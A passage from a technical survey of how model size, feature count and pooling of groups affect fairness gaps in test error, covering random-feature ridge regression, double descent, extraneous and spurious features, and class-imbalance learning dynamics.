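| Separate lines | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One line | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| One slope, separate intercepts | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The single line fitted to the pooled data has an amplification ratio of about 1.6, and here pooling makes both groups worse off. More data would not help. Adding group membership as a feature gives each group its own intercept and removes most of the extra gap. However, two students in different groups with the same knowledge then get different predictions on average.

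Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets. The gap in squared error grew in data on crime rates, where the groups' features differed greatly in mean and variance. In law-school data divided by race, where 86 per cent of the students were white, the gap grew only when the model had no access to group membership. It did not grow in the same data divided by sex, or in data on secondary-school students, where the groups were similar in size and variance.

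## How the number of features and the size of the model change the gap

In every linear model so far, the number of trainable weights equalled the number of features, but widening a neural network adds weights without changing the data. To vary the two quantities separately, Subramonian and colleagues put a layer of random weights in front of ridge regression. This is about the simplest model that can grow while its data stay the same.

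### A network with a frozen first layer

The first layer turns an example's $d$ features into $m$ new numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the features. The second layer multiplies each new number by a trainable weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = x^\top S\,\eta$$

$S$ is a fixed $d \times m$ matrix of random Gaussian numbers, and $\eta$ is a vector of $m$ weights fitted by ridge regression. Unlike a real network, this model trains only its second layer and doesn't apply a nonlinear function to the hidden values, so its prediction is still a weighted sum of the original features, with weights $S\eta$.

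The parameters-to-samples ratio $\psi = m/n$ includes only the second layer's parameters. A pooled set of 400 examples with 800 features and 200 hidden units has $\varphi = 2$ and $\psi = 0.5$. If the two groups are equally large, each separate model has 200 examples, so at the same width its $\psi$ is 1.

The hidden numbers are all sums of the same $d$ features, so widening the model beyond $m = d$ doesn't let it express anything new. It can adjust its predictions in only $\min(m, d)$ independent ways, and it can fit $n$ examples exactly only if $m$ and $d$ are both at least $n$. Subramonian and colleagues map the gaps over $\varphi$ and $\psi$ in phase diagrams, which therefore have boundaries at $\psi = 1$, $\varphi = 1$ and $\psi = \varphi$.

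As before, the groups have Gaussian features and can differ in spread, noise and rule. In the theory, group 1's true weights are random, and group 2's are group 1's plus an independent random difference. Changing the size of that difference changes how far the rules disagree. The numbers of examples, features and hidden units all grow without limit while their ratios stay fixed.

### From random matrices to a few equations

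The trained weights depend on three large random matrices: the features of group 1, the features of group 2 and the frozen layer $S$. Each group's risk is an average over products and inverses of these matrices. Free probability, a branch of mathematics, makes such averages tractable. It derives the average behaviour of a sum or product of large random matrices from the properties of each matrix, somewhat as ordinary probability does for independent numbers. As the matrices grow, the fluctuations of their individual entries average out.

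Much of the algebra is mechanical, and *auto-fpt* (Subramonian and Dohmatob, 2025) describes a Python tool that takes an expression in random matrices and returns the fixed-point equations to solve. Each unknown in these equations appears in the formulas for the others, so a computer can start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the values settle.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, use the same model and write the equations compactly. The unknowns are $\delta$, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and they satisfy

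$$\psi\lambda = (\psi - 1)\,\delta + \delta^2\Big(\frac{p_1}{\rho_1} + \frac{p_2}{\rho_2}\Big)$$

$$\rho_s = \delta + \psi\varphi\;\overline{\mathrm{tr}}\;\Sigma_s\Big[\varphi I + \psi\Big(\frac{p_1}{\rho_1}\Sigma_1 + \frac{p_2}{\rho_2}\Sigma_2\Big)\Big]^{-1}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the average of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The ratio $\delta/\rho_s$ is the model's error on a training example from group $s$ divided by the error it would have made had that example been left out of training. A ratio near 1 means that training on an example hardly changes the model's prediction for it, and a ratio of 0 means that the model fits the example exactly. As the penalty approaches zero, the average of the two groups' ratios, weighted by group size, approaches $1 - \min(m,d)/n$, or zero once $m$ and $d$ both reach $n$.

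For two groups of equal size with feature variances 2 and 1, $\varphi = 2$ and $\psi = 0.5$, the ratios are 0.41 for the wide group and 0.59 for the narrow one. The model fits the wide group's training examples more tightly, but it may not predict that group's new examples better.

A second step turns these quantities into risks. Because the groups share one set of weights, the two risks come from a small system of linear equations. The main theorem of Subramonian and colleagues gives each group's risk as

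$$R_s \approx B_s + V_s$$

The variance $V_s$ is the part of the risk due to label noise, with one contribution from each group's labels. The bias $B_s$ is the risk that would remain with noiseless labels. It includes error from the compromise between the two groups' rules, from features that a small model can't represent, and from weights that too few examples leave undetermined. "Bias" here is the statistical term and doesn't refer to unfairness. The same formulas give the risk of a separate model for one group when that group's share of the data goes to 1.

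The theorem assumes that the two covariance matrices commute, meaning the groups vary along the same principal directions, though possibly by different amounts. This assumption fails if different combinations of features vary together in the two groups. It holds whenever the features within each group are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Where the separate models peak

For separate models in this simple case, the equations reduce to formulas short enough to check by hand. Let $\theta_s$ be the squared length of the group's true weights, $n_s$ its number of examples and $a_s$ its feature variance. If $m$ is smaller than both $d$ and $n_s$, the vanishing-penalty risk is

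$$R_s = \frac{a_s\theta_s\,(1 - m/d) + \sigma_s^2\, m/n_s}{1 - m/n_s}$$

The first term in the numerator is the part of the true rule that $m$ random combinations of features can't capture. This missing part acts as additional label noise. As $m$ approaches $n_s$, the denominator goes to zero and the risk rises sharply, because the model has just enough parameters to fit every example and needs very large weights to do it.

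If $m$ and $d$ are both larger than $n_s$, the model fits its training data exactly and the risk is

$$R_s = a_s\theta_s\Big(1 - \frac{n_s}{d}\Big)\frac{m}{m - n_s} + \sigma_s^2\Big(\frac{n_s}{d - n_s} + \frac{n_s}{m - n_s}\Big)$$

As the model grows, test risk rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob credit a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues with bringing it to wide attention, though they trace similar behaviour back to 1995.

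If instead $m \ge d$ and $d < n_s$, the model is ordinary least squares. Its expected risk has no peak at $m = n_s$ and, as before, doesn't depend on the group's feature variance.

With two equal groups, $n_s$ is half of $n$, so the separate models peak at $\psi = 0.5$. The pooled model trains on all $n$ examples and peaks at $\psi = 1$. Equal label noise adds the same amount to both separate risks, so it cancels in the separate gap.

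### A walk across the phase diagram

The running example has equal groups, feature variances 2 and 1, and a noise variance of 1. The true weights have squared lengths 2 and 3, and the difference between them has squared length 1. With twice as many features as examples ($\varphi = 2$), the equations give these risks in the limit of no penalty:

| $\psi$ | Separate, group 1 | Separate, group 2 | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Separate gap | Pooled gap | Ratio |
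|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 3.81 | 4.48 | 3.21 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 8.00 | 6.25 | 5.45 | 3.63 | 1.75 | 1.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 8.33 | 4.96 | infinite | 3.37 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11.33 | 9.08 | 16.92 | 9.12 | 2.25 | 7.80 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 5.83 | infinite | infinite | 1.50 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 2.75 | 4.72 | 2.86 | 0.79 | 1.86 | 2.4 |
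| no limit | 3.33 | 2.58 | 4.25 | 2.62 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 2.2 |

The small penalty that Subramonian and colleagues use makes the infinite entries large but finite. The ratio is below 1 for $\psi$ between about 0.28 and 0.60, around the size at which the separate models peak. It then rises steeply to a peak at $\psi = 1$ and falls slowly after that.

The ratio dips at $\psi = 0.5$ only because the separate models are so much worse there, not because pooling makes the model fairer. The pooled gap is 3.37, about twice its value at $\psi = 0.25$. Both groups do benefit from pooling at this size, but mostly because it keeps the model away from its interpolation threshold.

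Group 1, whose features vary more, has the higher risk throughout the table. With plentiful data, its larger variance pulled the shared weights towards its own rule, which gave it an advantage. This effect disappears in a model that fits every example exactly. Doubling both sides of $x^\top w = y$ does not change the constraint it puts on the weights, so, apart from noise, group 1 has no more influence on them than a group whose features vary less. A given error in the weights still adds twice as much to group 1's risk, and group 1 no longer has the advantage that offset this.

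For $\psi > 1$, the pooled gap in this example is exactly $1.63 + 2.13/(\psi - 1)$. The gap falls slowly towards 1.63 as $\psi$ grows, and the model needs about 14 times as many parameters as examples to bring it within 10 per cent of that value.

When there are fewer features than examples, as at $\varphi = 0.25$, neither the pooled model nor the separate ones can fit their training data exactly at any size, so there is no peak. The separate gap falls from 0.67 at $\psi = 0.125$ to 0.33 at $\psi = 0.2$ and to zero at $\psi = 0.25$, where the model has as many hidden numbers as features. The pooled gap falls from 0.70 to 0.43 to 0.19 at the same points, then stays at 0.19 however large the model gets. The ratio of the pooled gap to the separate gap rises from 1.05 to 1.28 and then to infinity. Over this range the pooled gap shrinks and predictions improve for both groups, but a reader who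 saw only the ratio would conclude that larger models are less fair.

With even more data, widening the model can change which group does worse. At $\varphi = 0.05$, group 1 has the higher pooled risk in small models. These models leave out part of the rule, which raises group 1's risk more because its features have larger variance. In large models, group 2 has the higher risk, as in classical ridge regression. The pooled gap is zero when $m$ is about 88 per cent of $d$, but finding that size requires measuring each group's performance.

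Between $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 1$, only the pooled model has more examples than features. At $\varphi = 0.75$, the pooled gap stops changing once $m$ reaches $d$. The pooled gap is then 3.07 and the separate gap is 1.00. The separate gap keeps falling as the models grow and ends at 0.33, so the ratio of the pooled gap to the separate gap rises from about 3 to about 9, even though the pooled model's performance doesn't change.

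For very large models, the frozen layer makes no difference and the results match those of classical ridge regression. What remains is the effect of the number of features:

| $\varphi$ | Separate gap | Pooled gap | Worse-off group under pooling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 | 2 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 3.07 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 19.2 | 1 | 40 |
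| 1.05 | 0.52 | 20.3 | 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.2 |

Near $\varphi = 1$, making the model bigger doesn't move it out of the problematic range, because the number of features limits it to about as many independent adjustments as there are examples, whatever its width. A practitioner would need to change the number of features or examples, or use a substantial regularization penalty. With very many features per example, the ratio goes to 1 because neither kind of model learns much and both gaps mainly reflect how strongly the labels vary in each group.

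### Double descent at two sizes

One could object that double descent alone explains this pattern. Separate models each have half the data, so their test error peaks at half the model size. The ratio of two curves that peak at different sizes will always have a dip and a spike, even without any notable interaction between the groups.

Subramonian and colleagues reply that amplification also occurs far from the peaks. The example partly supports this. At $\varphi = 0.25$ there is no double descent, yet the ratio is 1.28 at $\psi = 0.2$, where the separate gap is large enough for the ratio to be meaningful. At $\varphi = 2$ the ratio is still 2.2 for models of unlimited size.

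The comparison is cleaner if each separate model has as many training examples as the pooled model, so that both kinds peak at $\psi = 1$. At $\varphi = 2$, the separate gap would then be 1.17 at $\psi = 0.25$, 1.00 at $\psi = 2$ and 0.50 for models of unlimited size. The dip and the infinite spike disappear, and the ratio rises from 1.6 at $\psi = 0.25$ to about 4.3 at the shared peak, then settles at 3.3. The difference in training-set size therefore explains the dip and the spike, but it doesn't explain why the ratio stays above 1 and, if anything, it hides some of the amplification.

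Double descent also affects the unlimited model at $\varphi = 2$. Label noise contributes 0.75 of its pooled gap of 1.63, and this part has the form $0.75/(\varphi - 1)$, which is the far slope of the peak at $\varphi = 1$. Without noise, the pooled gap would be 0.88 against a separate gap of 0.75, which is still amplification, but by a ratio of 1.2 rather than 2.2. The paper's reply holds if "far from the peaks" means far from the peak in the number of features as well as in the number of parameters.

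### How well simulations match

Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory by training the models on 400 simulated examples and averaging the results over 25 runs. The simulated gaps generally followed the predicted curves, including the dip and the peak in the ratio.

We should expect close agreement, since the simulated data satisfied every assumption except infinite size. For a separate model with 200 examples, the exact formula for finite samples replaces $1/(1 - m/n_s)$ with $(n_s - 1)/(n_s - m - 1)$. The two differ by half a per cent at 100 hidden numbers and by 11 per cent at 190, close to the threshold. The infinite-size limit is thus accurate for quite small datasets except near the peaks, where individual runs also vary the most.

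The simulations are a good check on the algebra, and free-probability calculations this long need one, but the simulations can't show that the model resembles a neural network.

### More peaks in the pooled model

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob found that the pooled model can have peaks of its own below $\psi = 1$. They studied two groups that follow the same rule and have noiseless labels, but the features of one group are spread far more widely than those of the other. In their main case, $\Sigma_2 = \varepsilon\Sigma_1$ with a tiny $\varepsilon$. The risk of both groups then peaks near $m = n_1$, the number of examples in the wide group, and again at $m = n$.

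This happens because the narrow group's features are so small that they hardly influence the fit while the model still has errors to correct in the wide group. A model with fewer than $n_1$ hidden numbers behaves almost as if the narrow group weren't there, and at $n_1$ it reaches an interpolation threshold for the wide group alone. Only a larger model has hidden numbers left to fit the narrow group. With more groups, each much narrower than the last, a peak appears each time the model becomes large enough to fit one more group. In a simulation with groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, the peaks came at 50, 150, 350 and 600 hidden numbers, as predicted.

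This happens only when the variances are very different. In that simulation they were 1, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. With variances of 2 and 1, as in the running example, the pooled risk rises past $m = n_1$ without a separate peak.

Groups can also differ in how their variance is distributed over the features. In another simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the variance of the $j$-th feature fell off as $1/j$ in one group and as $1/j^{2.2}$ in the other. The additional peak was at 250 hidden numbers when the first group made up a quarter of the data, at 500 when it made up half, and at 750 when it made up three-quarters. The second peak stayed at 1,000 in all three cases.

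Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob repeated both experiments with images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the peaks appeared in the expected places, so the inputs needn't be Gaussian. The tests are weaker evidence about real tasks, because the labels came from a random linear rule instead of the contents of the pictures, and the second group consisted of images with shrunk or otherwise transformed pixel values.

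On fairness, the paper also concludes that the disparity between the groups can be arbitrarily large, since the wide group's risk is $1/\varepsilon$ times the narrow group's when $\Sigma_2 = \varepsilon\Sigma_1$. This is true but mostly a matter of units. Both groups' labels come from the same weights, so shrinking the inputs also shrinks the labels, and the model explains exactly the same fraction of the label variation in each group. The paper's example of two hospitals that record the same measurements in different units doesn't quite fit, because changing the units of the inputs would change the true weights but not the patients' outcomes.

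The paper does not compare the pooled model with separate models, but its formulas allow the comparison. For equal groups with $\varphi = 2$, uncorrelated features of equal variance within each group and a vanishing $\varepsilon$, the amplification ratio is 1 in models with fewer than $n_1$ hidden numbers. It is 1.7 at $\psi = 0.75$, infinite at $\psi = 1$, 1 again at $\psi = 2$ and 0.67 for models of unlimited size. The pooled model has a new peak at $m = n_1$, but the ratio drops there because the wide group's separate model has a higher peak at the same point. When groups share a rule and their labels have no noise, a sufficiently large pooled model narrows the gap.

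### Wider neural networks

In the most relevant experiment on real images, Bell and Sagun widened a ResNet-18 and saw the amplification ratio fall quickly to almost 1. Subramonian and colleagues say their framework accounts for Bell and Sagun's work. At $\varphi = 2$, the ratio does fall as the model grows past $\psi = 1$, but it would end close to 1 only with more features per example, or with groups that have more similar rules and less noise.

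But the theory can also produce a rising ratio, so the match depends on which value of $\varphi$ applies. Each picture in CIFAR-100 has 3,072 pixel values, and the four classes in each task contain 12,000 pictures. If pixel values count as features and the test images are left out, $\varphi$ is around 0.3. In that range, the linear theory with equal noise predicts a ratio that rises with width, because the separate gap goes to zero. It also predicts that no model can fit the training data exactly, but the pooled ResNet-18 did in the original task.

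Pixels are probably the wrong thing to count, because a nonlinear network can construct many more features than it has inputs. Its effective $\varphi$ may therefore be well above 1, but nobody has measured it for these networks. Until someone does, we can explain the ResNet-18 result with the theory only after the fact.

LeNet and ResNet-18, the smaller networks, differ in much more than size, so comparing them is a poor test of whether they follow the same curve. LeNet, with its ratio of 0.84, could be near the dip and ResNet-18 beyond the peak, but LeNet's lower accuracy could also explain the difference. A better experiment would widen a single network from far too small to far too large, and train pooled and separate versions at every width. If the theory carries over, the ratio should fall below 1 near the width at which the separate networks first fit their training data, then rise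 sharply near the width at which the pooled network does. The experiment with coloured digits also varied width, but its pooled gap was low throughout and showed no such pattern.

There is some evidence that trained networks have the peak this would require. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found that a convolutional network's test error on CIFAR-10 was highest near the size at which the network began to fit its training data, then fell steadily as the network grew. A simpler network trained on handwritten digits first fitted its training data perfectly at about 2.8 parameters per example. Its test accuracy was 95.4 per cent at that size and kept rising, to 96.9 per cent at 93 parameters per example. The threshold in a trained network evidently doesn't have to be one parameter per example. Neither experiment split the results by group.

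Training time makes such experiments harder to interpret. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports a network with one hidden layer whose test error fell for the second time between 50 and 1,000 hidden units, then rose again at larger widths. Longer training reduced the error of the wide networks, but very slowly. Changing the learning rate and training for 4,000 passes through the data removed the second rise. The linear theory solves for the fully trained weights, so it doesn't describe a wide network that hasn't finished training. If a study of group gaps trained every width for the same number of steps, incomplete training could look like an effect of size.

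The theory's most serious simplification may be its frozen first layer. With that layer frozen, widening the model adds random combinations of features that are no better suited to one group than to the other. When the first layer is trained, the network learns its features, and a narrow network may use its limited capacity for features that suit the easier group. This is essentially what Bell and Sagun think happens. We can't use the linear model to test this explanation, because it doesn't learn features.

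Nonlinearity could also move the thresholds. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob cite a 2020 analysis of very wide networks by Adlam and Pennington, which found a second peak when the number of parameters is proportional to the square of the number of examples. If that result extends to groups, separate models with half the data would reach their second peak at a quarter of the size at which the pooled model reaches its own, and the ratio could dip and spike again at sizes far beyond $\psi = 1$.

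Subramonian and colleagues plan several extensions, including wide, fully trained networks, non-Gaussian data, missing features and more than two groups. The 2026 work on multiple peaks covers more than two groups, but it keeps the frozen layer and the linear activation. No equivalent theory of group gaps in trained nonlinear networks seems to have appeared yet.

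## Features that vary in only one group

Every feature in the examples so far varied in both groups, even if it varied more in one. But suppose a hospital orders a certain blood test for only a tenth of its patients and records a zero for everyone else. A model trained on all the patients can learn what the result means only from that tenth.

Subramonian and colleagues studied this situation in their random-projection model, with a majority that supplies 90 per cent of the data. Core features vary in both groups. Extraneous features vary only in the minority and are always zero in the majority. If a share $\pi$ of the $d$ features is core, the two covariance matrices are

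$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} a\,I_{\pi d} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} a\,I_{\pi d} & 0 \\ 0 & b_2\,I_{(1-\pi)d} \end{pmatrix}$$

so core features have variance $a$ in both groups and extraneous features have variance $b_2$ in the minority. Both groups have the same labelling rule and the same label noise. Extraneous features differ from spurious ones in that they help to determine the minority's labels, so a model that ignores them loses some information.

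The main example has 400 training points, 360 from the majority group and 40 from the minority group. Half the features are core, and the other settings are $a = 2$, $b_2 = 0.2$ and a noise variance of 1.

### A peak that moves

In the pooled model, the minority's test risk peaks at a model size that grows with the features-to-samples ratio $\varphi$ until the peak reaches $\psi = 1$, where the model has as many parameters as examples. The peak is closer to $\psi = 1$ when more of the features are core, and steeper when the extraneous features vary more.

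Counting what the data can determine explains where the peak falls. At $\varphi = 1$ there are 200 core and 200 extraneous features. The 360 majority examples are enough to determine the 200 core weights, but the 40 minority examples can pin down only 40 combinations of the 200 extraneous weights. Together the data impose 240 conditions. At 240 hidden numbers the weights therefore become very large, as at any interpolation threshold. This doesn't hurt the majority, whose extraneous features are zero. It does hurt new minority cases, whose extraneous features vary in directions that the 40 training examples never covered. In general the peak is at

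$$\psi_{\text{peak}} = \pi\varphi + p_2$$

where $p_2$ is the minority's share of the data. In this example the formula holds for $\varphi$ between 0.2 and 1.8. At higher values the model can fit every example exactly once it has 400 hidden numbers, so the peak stays at $\psi = 1$. Each value of $\varphi$ has only one such peak, and the different thresholds that Subramonian and colleagues report belong to different curves.

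The peak doesn't move when each group has its own model. The minority's model trains on 40 examples that vary in every feature, so its risk peaks at 40 hidden numbers whenever there are more than 40 features. The majority's model can peak only at 360. The peak moves in the pooled model because one group's data determine the core weights, while the other group's data have to determine the rest.

Beyond the peak, the majority's risk stops changing and the minority's falls. For $\varphi = 1$ the theory gives

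$$\text{pooled gap} = 0.64 + \frac{0.32}{\psi - 0.6}$$

If $b_2$ is 2 instead of 0.2, the 0.32 becomes 1.21 and the 0.64 becomes 1.36. The 1.21 is the steeper rise in the simulations.

### The gap that remains

A gap of 0.64 therefore remains however large the model gets. For a model of unlimited size, with $\varphi$ in the same range, the pooled risks are

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma^2\pi\varphi}{p_1 - \pi\varphi}$$

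$$R_2 = R_1 + b_2\Big(1 - \pi - \frac{p_2}{\varphi}\Big) + (\sigma^2 + R_1)\,\frac{p_2}{(1-\pi)\varphi - p_2}$$

The second term of $R_2$ comes from the part of the extraneous rule that the model can't learn from 40 examples. The last term comes from noise. The model fits the minority's training labels exactly, so its extraneous weights absorb both the random errors in those labels and the errors in its core weights.

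| $\varphi$ | Peak, in hidden numbers | Majority, pooled or separate | Minority, pooled | Minority, separate | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90 | 0.16 | 4.83 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 240 | 1.25 | 1.89 | 1.11 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 340 | 5.00 | 6.01 | 1.10 | 0.3 |

The majority has the same risk with either kind of model. The pooled model can fit every minority example by adjusting the extraneous weights, so it learns nothing about the core weights from those examples. The minority does worse with pooling in every row, including the last, where the ratio is below 1 only because the majority's own model performs so badly. The setting is also harsh, since none of these models gives the minority a risk below 1.1, which is what predicting zero for everyone would give.

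Subramonian and colleagues observe that the minority's risk in large models is generally highest when $\varphi$ is close to 1. In this example, the formula gives the highest risk at $\varphi$ near 0.2, where there are as many extraneous features as minority examples, and near 1.8, where there are as many core features as majority examples. If nearly all the features are core, the upper value drops to about 0.9, which is closer to what they describe.

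### Removing features

Deleting the extraneous features would help both groups here. Without them ($\varphi = 1$), the model would have 200 features and 400 examples, and every example would be informative about the core weights. The majority's risk would fall from 1.25 to 1.01, the minority's from 1.89 to 1.11, and the gap from 0.64 to 0.10.

Deleting a feature can sometimes do harm. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses linear models with more features than examples and no label noise. In one of its examples, the label is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and a spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$, so its label is 2 and $s$ is 1. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit this example are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on the others. With $s$, the smallest weights are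 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which is equivalent to weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three core features. The weight for $z_2$ now happens to be right, but the weight for $z_3$ is further from the correct value than before. Removing $s$ would therefore hurt a group that varies mostly in $z_2$ and help one that varies mostly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data so that $s$ and the label are unrelated does not determine whether removing $s$ helps or hurts.

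They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled pictures. One task was to recognise a handwritten digit shown beside a second digit that matched it 90 per cent of the time. Another was to detect lipstick in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Group | Accuracy with the spurious feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, matching | 96.6 | 94.8 |
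| Digits, different | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 95.0 | 84.1 |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by about a point or less and raised the worst-off group's accuracy by much more. The models in both columns were trained on all the groups, so the experiment measures the effect of the feature and can't show the effect of pooling.

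In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) had already proposed deleting features for a different reason. They studied label-rate amplification, in which a classifier predicts one class more often than it occurs. In their synthetic data, the two classes were equally common. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and 1,000 weak, noisy features all pointed to the same class. A logistic classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent predicted that class 24 percentage points too often. With limited data, gradient descent gives weak features slightly too much weight. Because the weak features all pointed to one class, these errors added up instead of cancelling out. The effect shrank as the training set grew.

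Leino and colleagues then kept only the most influential features, using a search to choose how many. On a prostate dataset, the excess fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7 to 90.2 per cent. For a deep network that predicted whether annotators had called a CelebA face attractive, the excess fell from 7.7 to 0.2 points, with accuracy almost unchanged. The method hardly helped on the synthetic data that inspired it, where the excess fell only to 23.6 points. Subramonian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weak features hurt minority groups, but it compared classes rather than demographic groups and included no separate models.

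### Memorising the minority

The best-known evidence that larger models can hurt a minority comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Networks had to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Each combination of label and spurious attribute, such as blond and male, was a group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, then varied the size of the model.

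On CelebA, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6 per cent on its worst group. Wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors above 60 per cent, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, while every model large enough to fit the training data had one of at least 42.4 per cent.

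The proposed mechanism is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A large model can fit the data by learning the background and memorising the few birds in the wrong place, or by learning what the birds look like and memorising every picture where the bird is hard to make out. Using the background takes less memorising if it is a clearer signal than the bird and the exceptions are rare. In a linear version, training favours small weights, and their squared size grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the background, but with the total number of examples if it uses the bird. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for an extreme majority, at least 2,000 examples in 2,001, a sufficiently overparameterised classifier is wrong on at least two-thirds of its worst group. A model without spare features for memorising can keep that error below a quarter.

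Their simulations support this account. Increasing model size no longer raised the worst group's error when the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the spurious signal. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal also prevented the increase. On CelebA this left 3.4 per cent of the data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent.

The remaining gap that Subramonian and colleagues cite in support of this finding is weak evidence for it. In their theory, the model does worse on the minority because there are too few minority examples to determine the weights of that group's own features. In the image tasks, it does worse because it has learned a rule that works for the majority. The trends also differ, since the theoretical gap shrinks as models grow past the peak. Finally, the image results depend on the weighted loss. With ordinary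 training, which the theory describes, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size.

Their experiments can't give an amplification ratio either. Each group contains only one label, so a separate model for each group could score perfectly by always predicting that label. A comparison with separate models would need groups defined by the attribute alone, such as men and women.

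### Larger models in later work

Later studies of model size also measure groups within a single model. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used ordinary training because group labels are often missing. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and on a language task, but size did not help networks trained from scratch. These findings are compatible with the 2020 result, which concerned weighted training.

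Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in theory in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* They gave two groups the same features but different labelling rules, and found that enlarging a nonlinear random-feature model past its threshold lowered the minority's risk or left it unchanged. A plain linear model could get worse with size when its labels had little noise. In classification, size helped the minority if the two rules pointed in broadly similar directions and hurt it if they were opposed. Maity and colleagues call identical features the worst case for the minority, because a large model can't use them to tell the groups apart. The extraneous features are a counterexample, since the groups there share a rule and the gap exists only because their features differ.

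Model size may matter partly because it acts like a ridge penalty. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that a wide random-feature model behaves like a linear one with an effective penalty set by its number of parameters. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by how far a model's output still follows the original label after its core features are swapped for unrelated ones. In linear regression with enough data and no penalty, this reliance is zero in expectation. A penalty makes it positive, and the penalty that minimises average test error lies in a range where reliance still increases with the penalty. Choosing a model by its average error can therefore favour some reliance on the spurious feature.

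Recent results on large pretrained models are mixed. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models that link pictures with text on images of cars, in which the background and other objects could be misleading clues to the label. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both clues agreed with the label and only 0.16 when both contradicted it. The amount of training data stayed correlated with accuracy throughout. *$A^2$* (2026) compares image features from pretrained networks on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing. Features from a network with 21 million parameters gave 80.2 per cent accuracy, against 72.6 per cent for those from a network in the same family with 1.1 billion. On a harder version of Spawrious, the figures were 68.4 and 61.4 per cent.

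The advice to balance the data has an exception. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. Whether the largest number was odd or even served as a shortcut. When the shortcut was right half the time, and so was uninformative, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the true rule well enough to correctly classify every case where the shortcut was wrong. When it was right 90 per cent of the time, 23 of the 30 did so at some point in training. For one-layer networks with a single head, the same change reduced the number of successes from 10 to none.

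Chou and Hoang suggest that a capable network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the examples that fit it produce almost no learning signal and most of the signal comes from the exceptions. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they haven't tested it by intervening on the network. Their result also comes from a small artificial task, and they did not try the weighted training that Sagawa and colleagues used.

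## Why the majority is learned first, and what longer training changes

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average training loss fastest. That direction is a sum over examples, so a class with 60 times as many examples as another has roughly 60 times as much influence on the first steps. As a result, the loss on the smaller class can rise while the average falls.

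Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two classes' contributions to the gradient and $\alpha$ the angle between them. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on class B by about

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_B\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha), \qquad C = \frac{\lVert g_A\rVert}{\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

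so this loss falls only if $\cos\alpha > -1/C$. When the contributions are equally large, any angle short of exact opposition will do. When $C$ is 60, the angle has to be below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the smaller one worse.

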